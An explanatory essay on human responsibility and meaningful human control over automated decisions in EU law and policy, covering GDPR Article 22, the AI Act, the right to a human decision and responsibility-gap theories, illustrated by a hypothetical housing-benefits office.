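# Human responsibility and meaningful human control over automated decisions in European policy

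## Automated decisions and the people around them

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of technology to make decisions about people, with or without human involvement. The technology may be a recent AI model or a few rules that a programmer wrote twenty years ago. Banks use ADM to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort applications, and governments to pay benefits and screen travellers at borders. European legislators, courts and scholars have argued for three decades about what people must do when a machine is involved in such decisions, and who is responsible when a decision is wrong.

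Much of that argument is now framed as a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Penner observed in *European Union*, a survey of EU policy for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that automated decision-making (ADM) systems were at the centre of many debates nominally about AI. She was writing when the Union still had 28 members, but her observation still holds. A claimant who loses her rent money has little reason to care whether the decision was made using a neural network or a spreadsheet formula.

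### One benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims for housing support each month. Software compares every claim with tax and payroll records and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Claims that score below 70 go straight to payment. The software flags the rest, about 80 a month, and a caseworker checks each one before she pays it, asks for more documents or refuses it.

The office uses two kinds of ADM. Nobody looks at the 920 claims below the threshold. For the other 80, the software provides decision support, meaning a system scores or recommends while a person formally decides. The caseworker signs the refusal letter, but how far the judgement is hers depends on what she can see on her screen and how much time she has. It may also depend on what her manager thinks of people who often disagree with the score.

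Hardly any of that is a property of the software, so researchers often study the socio-technical system, meaning the people, rules, organisations and machines as a whole. Suppose the office requires caseworkers to give a written reason for clearing a flagged claim but not for refusing one. Refusal is then quicker. If the manager drops the requirement, refusals may well fall, even though the software has not changed.

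The kind of software still makes some difference. If the score comes from hand-written rules, somebody can read them and work out why a claim got an 84. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the EU's 2024 law of that name, explains that with AI it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a given prediction. It may then be hard to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, and one of the guide's two examples is an application for a public benefit. The law partly follows this distinction, since it generally does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, however much harm those rules do.

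### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy papers describe the position of people in automated decision systems with three stock expressions: "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, lists all three as ways to achieve proper oversight.

Having a human in the loop means that no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The 80 flagged claims work this way, so they wait if the caseworker falls ill.

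With a human on the loop, the system acts by default and a person monitors it and can step in. The office would move to this arrangement if the software refused flagged claims by itself while a supervisor watched the refusals on a dashboard and could reverse them. If the supervisor fell ill, the refusals would still go out. The practical difference between the two arrangements is what happens when the person does nothing. The first is not always kinder to claimants, because a family whose claim was flagged by mistake goes without money while the claim waits in the queue.

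Human in command is a broader idea, meaning human authority over whether and how to use a system at all. In the example, the agency's director, or the minister above her, has this authority and can decline to buy the software, keep it away from disability claims, raise the threshold from 70 to 90, or switch the system off. The European Economic and Social Committee, a body of employers, trade unions and other interest groups that advises the EU institutions, recommended a human-in-command approach in May 2017. Penner reports that the committee also wanted recommendations on which decision procedures people can and cannot hand over to AI systems. That question is for someone in command, because a caseworker handling a flagged claim has no chance to raise it.

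One office can have all three arrangements at once. The terms describe only a person's position in the process, so an agency can truthfully report a human in the loop even when its caseworker approves every flag within ten seconds.

The two main EU laws use their own terms, which only partly overlap with the loop terms. Under the AI Act, human oversight means monitoring a system in use with the ability to disregard, reverse or stop it. For example, a supervisor might notice that refusals doubled overnight and halt the software. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), human intervention means a person's review of an individual decision, such as when an employee reopens a file because the claimant complained.

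### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a cleaner with two employers receives both wages in the same week because of a public holiday. The software treats that week as typical, infers that her income has risen, and scores her claim at 84. The caseworker, who has five minutes per claim, refuses it, and the cleaner falls behind on her rent. This raises the question of who is responsible.

Many people are responsible for the refusal in the causal sense. The developers at the software firm wrote the rule about weekly pay, the agency bought the product and set the threshold, the manager imposed the five-minute limit, and the caseworker clicked "refuse". If any of them had acted differently, the cleaner might have received her money. But causing something is a very weak form of responsibility. The payroll clerk who paid wages early because of the holiday also helped cause the refusal, and nobody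 would blame him.

On most accounts, a person who contributed to a bad outcome deserves moral blame only if she knew, or should have known, what was going wrong and could have done something about it. If the manager had already received three complaints about holiday pay and kept the five-minute limit anyway, most of the blame seems to be his. The caseworker saw a score and no payslips, so it is hard to see what she should have done. But if the payslips were open on her screen and she did not look at them, she deserves some of the blame. Small changes in the facts shift blame from one person to another, even though the causes of the outcome stay almost the same.

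Having to explain and justify a decision is a third matter, which policy papers usually call accountability. In the example it falls on the agency, and in practice on its director. Even if she started the job last week and did nothing wrong, she has to tell the cleaner, and perhaps an ombudsman or a judge, why the agency refused the claim. But she may be unable to explain it, because the software firm may be the only party that knows how the score came about.

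Liability, finally, is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A public body will often pay for mistakes its staff make at work, and may then try to recover the money from its supplier under their contract, though the details vary by country. The caseworker would probably pay nothing. So the firm's developers could well have made the original error, while the manager deserves the blame, the director has to explain what happened and the agency pays the compensation.

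In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament proposed detaching liability from people. It asked the Commission to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". According to Penner, about 285 politicians, researchers, industry leaders and other experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Economic and Social Committee also opposed it. The proposal could have settled only the last of the four questions. An electronic person with an insurance policy might have paid the cleaner's rent, but it could not have deserved blame, and people would still have had to justify the refusal.

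Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and places it on the market, and the agency is the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority. Under the GDPR, the agency is also the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. Neither law gives the caseworker or her manager a comparable title. Both laws mostly treat them as people working under the agency's authority, which matters if a later inquiry tries to establish which of them triggered the decision.

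### Who writes the rules, and with what force

Only some European texts on automated decisions are legally binding. Three European bodies have easily confused names. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the member states and passes laws with the European Parliament. The European Council consists of heads of state or government and sets the EU's general direction. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights.

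Binding EU law usually begins with a proposal from the Commission, which the Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend and adopt. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets requirements that each state must turn into national law, so the rules can differ more between states. The GDPR, whose Article 22 gives people a right against certain purely automated decisions, is a regulation. Penner points out that police and prosecutors work under a separate directive from the same 2016 reform. If a benefits office sends a suspicious claim to a fraud prosecutor, the file may therefore pass from one set of data protection rules to another.

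The AI Act, also a regulation, divides systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers prohibited practices, of which the European Commission currently counts nine. The next covers high-risk uses, which carry duties that include human oversight. The Commission's list of high-risk uses includes certain systems that govern access to essential public services. If the benefits software counts as AI, it is very likely a high-risk use.

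The Court of Justice of the EU decides what these laws mean, typically after a national court has sent it a question, and its interpretations bind courts throughout the Union. Before many rulings, an Advocate General publishes a non-binding opinion, which newspapers sometimes report as though it were the judgment. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes one such opinion, published on 1 October 2026, on whether a man who has left the Catholic Church can have the church erase his details from a baptismal register.

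The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, publishes guidelines on the GDPR. Courts may disagree with the guidelines, but agencies have good reason to read them closely because the same authorities investigate and fine. The guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in February 2018, give the denial of social benefits as an example of an effect serious enough to fall under Article 22. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and advises on draft laws.

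Ethics papers from expert groups have no legal force. The best known are the 2019 guidelines already mentioned, from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which Ó Fathaigh, a media law scholar in Amsterdam, describes as an independent group set up by the Commission. Its 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society, and they received more than 500 comments on a first draft. The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with human agency and oversight first and accountability last. In July 2020 the group turned these into a voluntary checklist that organisations can use to assess themselves. The AI Act cites the guidelines in its preamble, and it made human oversight a legal duty about five years after the group recommended it.

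The Council of Europe issues recommendations, which are voluntary, and conventions, which bind the states that ratify them. In May 2019 its foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and that work led to a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024.

Reports by researchers and campaigners bind no one either, but they are often the first to describe what is happening in a negotiation. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 organisations, has followed the EU's current effort to simplify its digital laws. The Commission's package would have rewritten Article 22, among much else. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that ministers' first compromise text appeared to drop that change, and welcomed this. EDRi takes a side in the debate and was reading an early draft, so its account needs some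 caution. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the ministers' eventual position and lists no change to automated decisions, which is consistent with EDRi's reading but does not confirm it.

The part of the package that concerns AI is already law. The law firm White & Case describes its main effect as delay in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems that were due on 2 August 2026 will now apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. For the benefits office, this means that the AI Act's oversight duties are law but do not yet apply, while the GDPR has applied for years. The data protection part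 of the package is still under negotiation. European leaders called in March 2026 for agreement on the simplification laws before the end of the year, according to a Council of the EU document, but in late November Legal 500 reported that negotiators were still waiting for the Parliament to adopt its position.

The main dates run as follows.

- 24 October 1995: The EU adopts the Data Protection Directive, with an early right against purely automated decisions.
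- 2017: The European Parliament asks the Commission to consider "electronic persons".
- 25 May 2018: The GDPR, adopted two years earlier, begins to apply and replaces the 1995 directive.
- 8 April 2019: The High-Level Expert Group presents its ethics guidelines.
- 7 December 2023: The Court of Justice rules on automated credit scores in a case about the German agency SCHUFA.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, with its duties phased in over several years.
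- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, its package of simplification laws.
- 27 July 2026: The AI part of the package enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties.
- 21 October 2026: Ministers agree their position on the GDPR changes, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

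## The case for a right to a human decision

Some legislators and scholars hold that a person must make certain decisions about another person, however accurate the machine. On this view, the cleaner whose claim scored 84 could object to software refusing it even if the software was right about her income. The case for a right to a human decision is supposed to hold even if human reviewers catch no errors, whereas the usual defence of human review depends on their catching them.

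*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three rights of different strengths: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt for a human decision instead of a machine's, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decisions altogether. The paper lists the EU, the United States, China, Canada and the African Union among those that have endorsed some such right. Only the last of the three rights fully matches the view above. A claimant who can only contest a decision, for example, is still refused by a machine first.

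### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the idea of a right to a human decision to sections 2 and 3 of France's 1978 data protection law. Section 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Section 3 gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law's opening article comes closest to giving a reason for these rules. It requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberty.

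Very few countries copied these provisions before the European Commission proposed something similar in 1990. The Commission gave two reasons, neither of which depends on computers making more mistakes than people. In 1990 it said that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. If a powerful institution decides solely from someone's "data shadow", the profile it holds on her, she loses any influence over the result. In 1992 it added that the output of sophisticated software looks objective, so an official "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate his own responsibilities.

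In the Commission's examples, an employer could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A cash machine could refuse a withdrawal, since checking a credit limit involves no judgement of anyone's personality. A bank could approve loans by score alone, but had to protect the applicant's interests when the score was bad, for instance by having a person study the case before the final answer. Members of the European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused, because a job-seeker and an employer are not on equal terms. The GDPR now contains an exception for explicit consent.

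Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave points out that this was unusual for a data protection law, because it regulated a type of decision, while most of the other rules regulated data handling. A member state could comply by letting people object, so automated decisions could go ahead when nobody did. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) write in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that authorities rarely enforced Article 15 and organisations easily got around it. Its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, is usually read as a prohibition with exceptions, and people can ask for human intervention under most of them.

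### Dignity

Anyone who passes judgement on an important part of a person's life owes her the chance to be heard as an individual who can explain herself. Software cannot hear her in this sense, because it only compares data about her with data about other people. So a human must make the judgement.

Bygrave reads the Commission's remarks about data shadows as a version of this argument, a worry that an organisation's often misleading image of a person will replace the person herself. He also suggests that the insult to a person of being judged by a machine could count as a significant effect under Article 15, at least where she had no reason to expect it. Lazcoz and de Hert, like several lawyers before them, compare her to Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who must deal with an authority that will not reason with him.

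But Kafka's court consists entirely of people, and a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a hearing. A caseworker with five minutes and a score on her screen is unlikely to provide one. At most, then, the argument supports a right to an attentive human decision, which requires much more than a signature. It is also unclear which decisions the right would cover. Bygrave would give the insult of an automated decision legal weight only if a considerable number of other people thought it reasonable to feel insulted. That makes the right depend partly on custom, and people who have grown up with automated credit decisions may not feel insulted.

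### Discretion and the individual case

*Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), by a Council of Europe committee of experts, takes a different approach. It states that certain elements of decision-making, such as discretion, cannot be automated and often disappear when an organisation automates a process people used to run. People rely on tacit knowledge and norms to notice when a rule should not apply to a case even though its wording covers it. A caseworker who has been paid early before a public holiday may see at once why the cleaner's income appears to have doubled.

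The argument concerns what is often called individual justice, which means deciding a person's case on its merits and not on a generalisation about people like her. Any rule or model uses a limited list of features, so some cases will depend on a feature that isn't on the list. Individual justice requires somebody to notice those cases and depart from the rule. If only people can do this, people must make the decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert cite a division of labour described by the researcher Reuben Binns, in which the algorithm finds patterns across many cases while a human reviewer looks at the circumstances of the individual case.

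The claim that only people can do this is the weak point. The Council of Europe's experts took it from earlier scholarship without testing it, and they declined to judge whether human or algorithmic decisions were better. Elsewhere they wrote that algorithms could not detect irony, which was reasonable in 2018 but is much harder to defend now that language models can read a claimant's letter. A model with access to the cleaner's payslips and a calendar might well spot the early wages.

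Still, noticing that a case calls for an exception is different from having the authority to make one. If a caseworker waives a rule for the cleaner, she changes the agency's policy in a small way, and somebody may have to defend the change to the next claimant. Improving the software doesn't resolve who should have that authority. A director could delegate it to a machine, but she would then have to defend that choice.

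### Contesting a decision

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that where the GDPR permits automated decisions, human intervention is mainly a means of securing the right to contest them. Their reasoning is roughly that a person should be able to challenge a decision that seriously affects her, and that a challenge is worth making only if whoever hears it can consider information the original process left out and can change the result. The automated process that produced the decision can do neither, so a human must hear the challenge. They therefore see human intervention by the organisation as a precondition for any control by the individual.

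The Council of Europe's experts reached a similar position from Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees the right to an effective remedy. They interpreted this as implying a right to a reasoned and individual decision. An organisation may automate its first response to a complaint, but the person must then be able to seek a higher level of internal review and, if that fails, go to court.

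This argument has a more modest conclusion than the previous two. The software may refuse the cleaner's claim as long as a person reopens the file when she asks. But she has to ask, and Binns objects that successful challenges take resources that some people have less of than others. He adds that people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to complain, so reviewers see only one kind of error. Lazcoz and de Hert largely accept this and conclude that an individual right offers only limited protection.

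### Keeping the organisation in command

They put more weight on the Commission's other worry, that officials would abdicate their responsibilities. An organisation must answer for the decisions it makes about people. Under the GDPR it must also be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, fairly and accurately. It can hardly show this if nobody on its staff understands the software's outputs or can change them. It must therefore keep people in the process who have the competence and authority to intervene, and be able to show what they contribute. The agency has this duty whether or not the cleaner complains.

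Lazcoz and de Hert argue that a single file cannot show whether a caseworker merely deferred to the software, since she may have agreed with the score because it was correct. An agency has to look at the pattern across many files, and at whether its staff have any incentive to disagree. Lazcoz and de Hert would do this through the data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for decisions of this kind and that the agency must keep up to date. If the assessment shows that reviewers simply apply the scores, the agency should try another arrangement. If no arrangement works, the decisions are in effect automated and unlawful unless an exception applies.

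Whether this argument supports a right to a human decision is less clear. It shows that people must control the system, but they might do that without deciding each case. A director who audits a large sample of refusals every month and is willing to switch the software off may have more control than one who employs ten exhausted caseworkers. Lazcoz and de Hert partly accept this when they write that human intervention "will not work without human governance".

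### Couriers and deleted posts

Two recent EU laws apply these ideas in narrower fields. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get work through apps, such as food couriers and taxi drivers. The EU institutions intend it to protect more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article in Internet Policy Review. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this provision does not contain the word "solely" or make an exception for consent. It is about as close as EU law comes to excluding machines from a decision, although it sets no standard for how carefully the human being must consider the case.

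Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and at least two were slow to start. In late September the German government had not published a draft, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the government to present a bill. An undated note by the law firm CMS, *From gig to guarantee*, reports that Hungary had taken no steps. These two cases don't show whether the other 25 member states met the deadline. Until a country transposes the directive, a courier there generally cannot rely on Article 10(5) against a private company that suspends her.

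The Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online platforms, has a weaker rule. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends her account, she can complain to the platform. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This puts the argument from contestability into law. Software may still remove the post in the first place, which is understandable given how many posts there are. Four years earlier, the Council of Europe's experts had reported strong suggestions that large platforms automated many of their responses to complaints. The operators who did review content reportedly worked under considerable time pressure and with minimal instructions. Article 20(6) may not change much, since one qualified employee can supervise a great many replies.

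### Does the right defeat its own purposes?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, is the most thorough recent critic of the right. Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the motivations for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts".

Adams-Prassl (2025) set out some of his reasons a year earlier, in *Should we ban automated decisions?* He argues that whether and how to respond to automation depends heavily on context, and that a single rule for consumer credit, health care, public services and employment will be too general to apply consistently, too detailed to make sense everywhere, or both. He finds that courts and data protection authorities across the EU contradict each other even on which decisions count as automated.

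He also argues that European legislators misunderstood the technical research on keeping a human in the loop. He says the research does not support an outright ban, even judged by the legislators' own goals, and that adding a person can make matters worse. His example is the "MABA-MABA trap", a term from Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that refers to old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the combination will keep the strengths of both. The combination can have faults that neither the human nor the algorithm had alone. For example, a caseworker who used to read every file closely may read less carefully once each file has a score at the top.

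In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is concerned with the drawbacks of requiring a human. She observes that legislators are most eager to impose this requirement where the stakes are highest, although she sees significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If she is right about the evidence, the requirement does the most damage where mistakes hurt people most.

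Human decisions can also be biased and opaque. The Council of Europe's experts conceded that researchers have repeatedly found bias by race, class and gender in hiring, and that many US states made risk-prediction software mandatory for parole decisions because of concerns about bias. They thought software was arguably better at excluding direct prejudice, such as an interviewer's reaction to an applicant's age. A caseworker may not know why she distrusted a claimant. An auditor can test software on a thousand claims that differ only in the surname, but can hardly do the same with her. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* also objects that a decision should not depend on which reviewer a person happens to get.

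Together, these objections are serious. If the cleaner exercises her right, somebody with no time to listen to her may make a decision that is less accurate, no less biased and barely better explained. Being treated this way would also do little for her dignity.

Defenders can rightly reply that a right which authorities rarely enforced has never had a fair test, but some thirty years of weak enforcement is also evidence about the design of the right. Adams-Prassl seems to have the stronger argument on a single general right for every sector. It is too early to say the same about the narrower rule for platform workers.

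The reply about bias is stronger, because a biased model applies the same bias to every claimant, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people whose files she handles, and a colleague may later reverse her decisions. The Council of Europe's experts feared that bias would become standard once it was built into software, and that officials would be less likely to question it because the software seemed neutral. They cited an investigation by journalists which found that software used to predict reoffending was biased against Black people. The journalists could discover this because software can be tested, so how much weight the reply deserves depends on whether organisations let outsiders run the tests.

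As for opacity, a caseworker's written reason may not be the real reason for the decision, but it gives the claimant something to contest. If the letter says the claimant's income rose in March, she can send in a payslip, but she can do little with a score of 84. Software can produce a sentence about March too, but someone at the agency still has to take responsibility for it.

Adams-Prassl also wants to keep people involved. He is open to targeted bans on automating particular decisions, such as terminating an employment contract. For other decisions, he would involve people "before the loop", where those affected help shape the system, "after the loop", where they challenge individual decisions, and "above the loop", where somebody regularly reviews the effects of the whole system. His position is fairly close to that of Lazcoz and de Hert, who also place little trust in an individual right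 by itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether a single general right should provide all these safeguards.

### If the machine is more accurate

Suppose the benefits office finds that caseworkers wrongly refuse five in every 100 flagged claims, while the software alone would wrongly refuse two. With 80 flagged claims a month, caseworkers would wrongly refuse four and the software 1.6. Insisting on human decisions would then wrongly deny housing support to between two and three more families a month.

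These figures weaken the argument from discretion most. If the claim was that people get better results in unusual cases, the figures already include those cases, and people did worse overall. The argument keeps its force only where there is no agreed right answer, for example on whether a platform should forgive a courier who missed her shifts to look after a dying parent.

Greater accuracy barely affects the argument from contestability. The families the software wrongly refuses still need somebody to reopen their files, and with fewer errors the office can give each complaint more time. But this argument justifies human review only on request. If software also became better at reviewing complaints, defenders of human review would need a reason other than accuracy to give a person the final say.

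Keeping the organisation in command may become more important as the software improves, because staff who almost never find an error will probably stop looking, and after a few years there may be nobody left who could recognise one. The remedy is regular audits and people with the skill and authority to stop the system, and requiring a signature on every letter would add little to these.

The argument from dignity does not depend on humans being more accurate than software, so more accurate software does not refute it. But where software is more accurate, insisting on a human decision means accepting more errors, and it would be hard to tell a family that lost its flat through such an error that a caseworker's attention was worth it. The argument is most plausible for a small group of decisions in which being judged is a large part of what happens to the person, such as a dismissal or a criminal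 sentence, and much weaker for a housing claim. French legislators drew a similar line in 1978, when they banned automated personality profiles as a basis for court judgments but allowed other bodies to use them as long as they were not the sole basis for a decision.

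## The case for meaningful human control

Supporters of meaningful human control start from the observation that a caseworker could sign every refusal letter without having any real control over the refusals. They want outcomes to respond to human reasons and to be traceable to people who understood what they were doing. Their position originally grew out of a concern about blame. Unlike supporters of a right to a human decision, they care little whether a person reads each file. Several of the best known work at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

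### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns during use, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. In one of his examples, an owner who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no owner could expect that. For a more complicated device, the operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for the results.

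The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has this control, because the machine follows a fixed program.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do in a given case.
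4. Supervision often cannot restore control, because the machine works too fast for a person to follow, has information she lacks, or serves places that have no expert.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control for others to hold her responsible fairly. This is the responsibility gap.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so it has to deal with the gap in morality and law.

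In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. It may be possible to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but nobody could have used that proof to predict this wait.

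The third step is the doubtful one. The manufacturer could not have predicted this delay, but it could have predicted that a lift that learns by trial and error would eventually strand somebody. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. The difference seems small, since people often blame each other for taking a risk even when nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would turn out.

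Matthias's argument also does not apply to hand-written rules, because somebody can read them. Yet if the benefits office uses such rules, it is still hard to say who is to blame for the refusal of the cleaner's claim.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that software can create a gap even if it does not learn.

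In a culpability gap, something goes wrong that people could have avoided, but everyone involved has a good excuse. The cleaner's refusal may be such a case. Large bureaucracies produced these cases long before they had computers, and political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Software involves more people and makes it harder for each of them to foresee the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

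The moral accountability gap is about ordinary explanations between people. If the cleaner asks the caseworker why she refused the claim, the caseworker may only be able to cite the number 84. A doctor who passes on a diagnosis from a deep learning system may be similarly unable to explain it to her patient. Engineers can also have this problem among themselves if they never discuss what their product is for.

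A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain an agency's decisions to a parliament, a court or the public. Software has moved much of the considerable discretion caseworkers once had to the programmers who turn the law into code and the analysts who select the data. Many of these people work for private contractors, which are not politically accountable and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Agencies also share far more data with each other than they used to, so a citizen with an error in her file may not know which agency to approach.

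Finally, active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals. A gap arises when people don't know they have this duty or can't fulfil it. The manager of a software company might believe that her job is to make life convenient for customers and that their privacy is someone else's concern. A caseworker might know that she should question the score but lack the training or courage to overrule it.

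Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use these distinctions to criticise remedies that close only one gap, such as schemes that compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. They are also cautious about explainable AI, the attempt to build systems whose reasoning people can follow. An expert who reconstructs a system's reasoning months after a mistake does not help anyone foresee that mistake. A manager at a car company who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads deserves blame for an accident even if nobody can explain what the vehicle did.

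### From weapons to civil policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK government policy by the British NGO Article 36, called for a duty under international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Seven months later, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the NGO asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control stops being meaningful.

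Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", and *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) suggests three reasons. It did not rule out every autonomous function, as a ban might have done. Diplomats without technical training could understand it. It also let them avoid the old dispute about what "autonomy" means. The word "meaningful" mattered because campaigners did not want a soldier to count as being in control if he pressed "fire" whenever a computer told him to, without understanding why.

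The phrase "meaningful human control" became vaguer as it grew popular. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". Some readers then took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems in general, and others control over the systems' critical functions.

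In 2023 the states in the Geneva talks asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the result.

The phrase entered European civil policy in March 2018 with the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The group is an independent body that advises the president of the European Commission, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its statement adopted the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control and therefore morally responsible, and applied it well beyond weapons. The statement was not binding, and the AI Act later used the term "human oversight" for the legal duties it imposed.

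### Tracking and tracing

By 2018, many people endorsed meaningful human control, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing largely on the philosophy of free will.

Two philosophers in that field, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, had asked when a person controls her actions in the way that moral responsibility requires. They proposed two conditions. First, her way of deciding must respond to reasons, so that in a good range of situations she would act differently if she had a strong reason to. A man with agoraphobia who cannot go into the street to help an injured neighbour does not meet this condition, because he sees the reason but cannot act on it. Second, her way of deciding must be her own, which involves accepting that others may judge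 her for its effects. A victim of brainwashing does not meet this second condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both tests to people and machines together, so the whole arrangement must meet each test. In the benefits office, the "way of deciding" consists of the software, the caseworker, her screen, her five minutes and the manager's rules.

Under the tracking condition, the arrangement must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend, however many machines stand between a person and the outcome. Good results so far do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolves had been standing in snow, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have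 labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition therefore also requires that the outcome would have been different if the facts had been different in a way that mattered morally.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive.

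Responsibility for what happens when someone uses a machine can often be traced to people other than the user. An airline pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system, for example, should check before takeoff that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a resulting crash. But if the designers made the check impossible, they may be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to build systems that users can examine.

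Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human operator must start each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, although they doubt that current weapons could meet the two conditions on a real battlefield.

### The benefits office again

The caseworker is in the loop, but the two conditions can fail all the same.

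The first condition is tracking. The law presumably aims to pay housing support to people with low incomes and refuse it to people who earn too much. The software is supposed to detect rising incomes, but it detects weeks with large payments into a bank account. The two usually occur together, though not in the cleaner's case. The tracking condition applies to the whole office, so the office could still meet it if a person made the distinction that the software cannot. But the caseworker sees only the score, so she refuses the claim whether the cleaner has had a pay rise or an early payday. The office therefore fails the condition, because it does not respond to the difference that should have decided the case.

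Tracing can fail at the same time. Suppose the developers know that the software mistakes early wages for higher wages. They do not feel responsible for the refusals, because they assume caseworkers will catch the odd cases. The caseworker accepts responsibility for what she signs, but she and the director both believe the software has compared the cleaner's income over several months. Tracing fails here because no one both understands the software and feels answerable for the refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers and military commanders, and they call it a responsibility gap.

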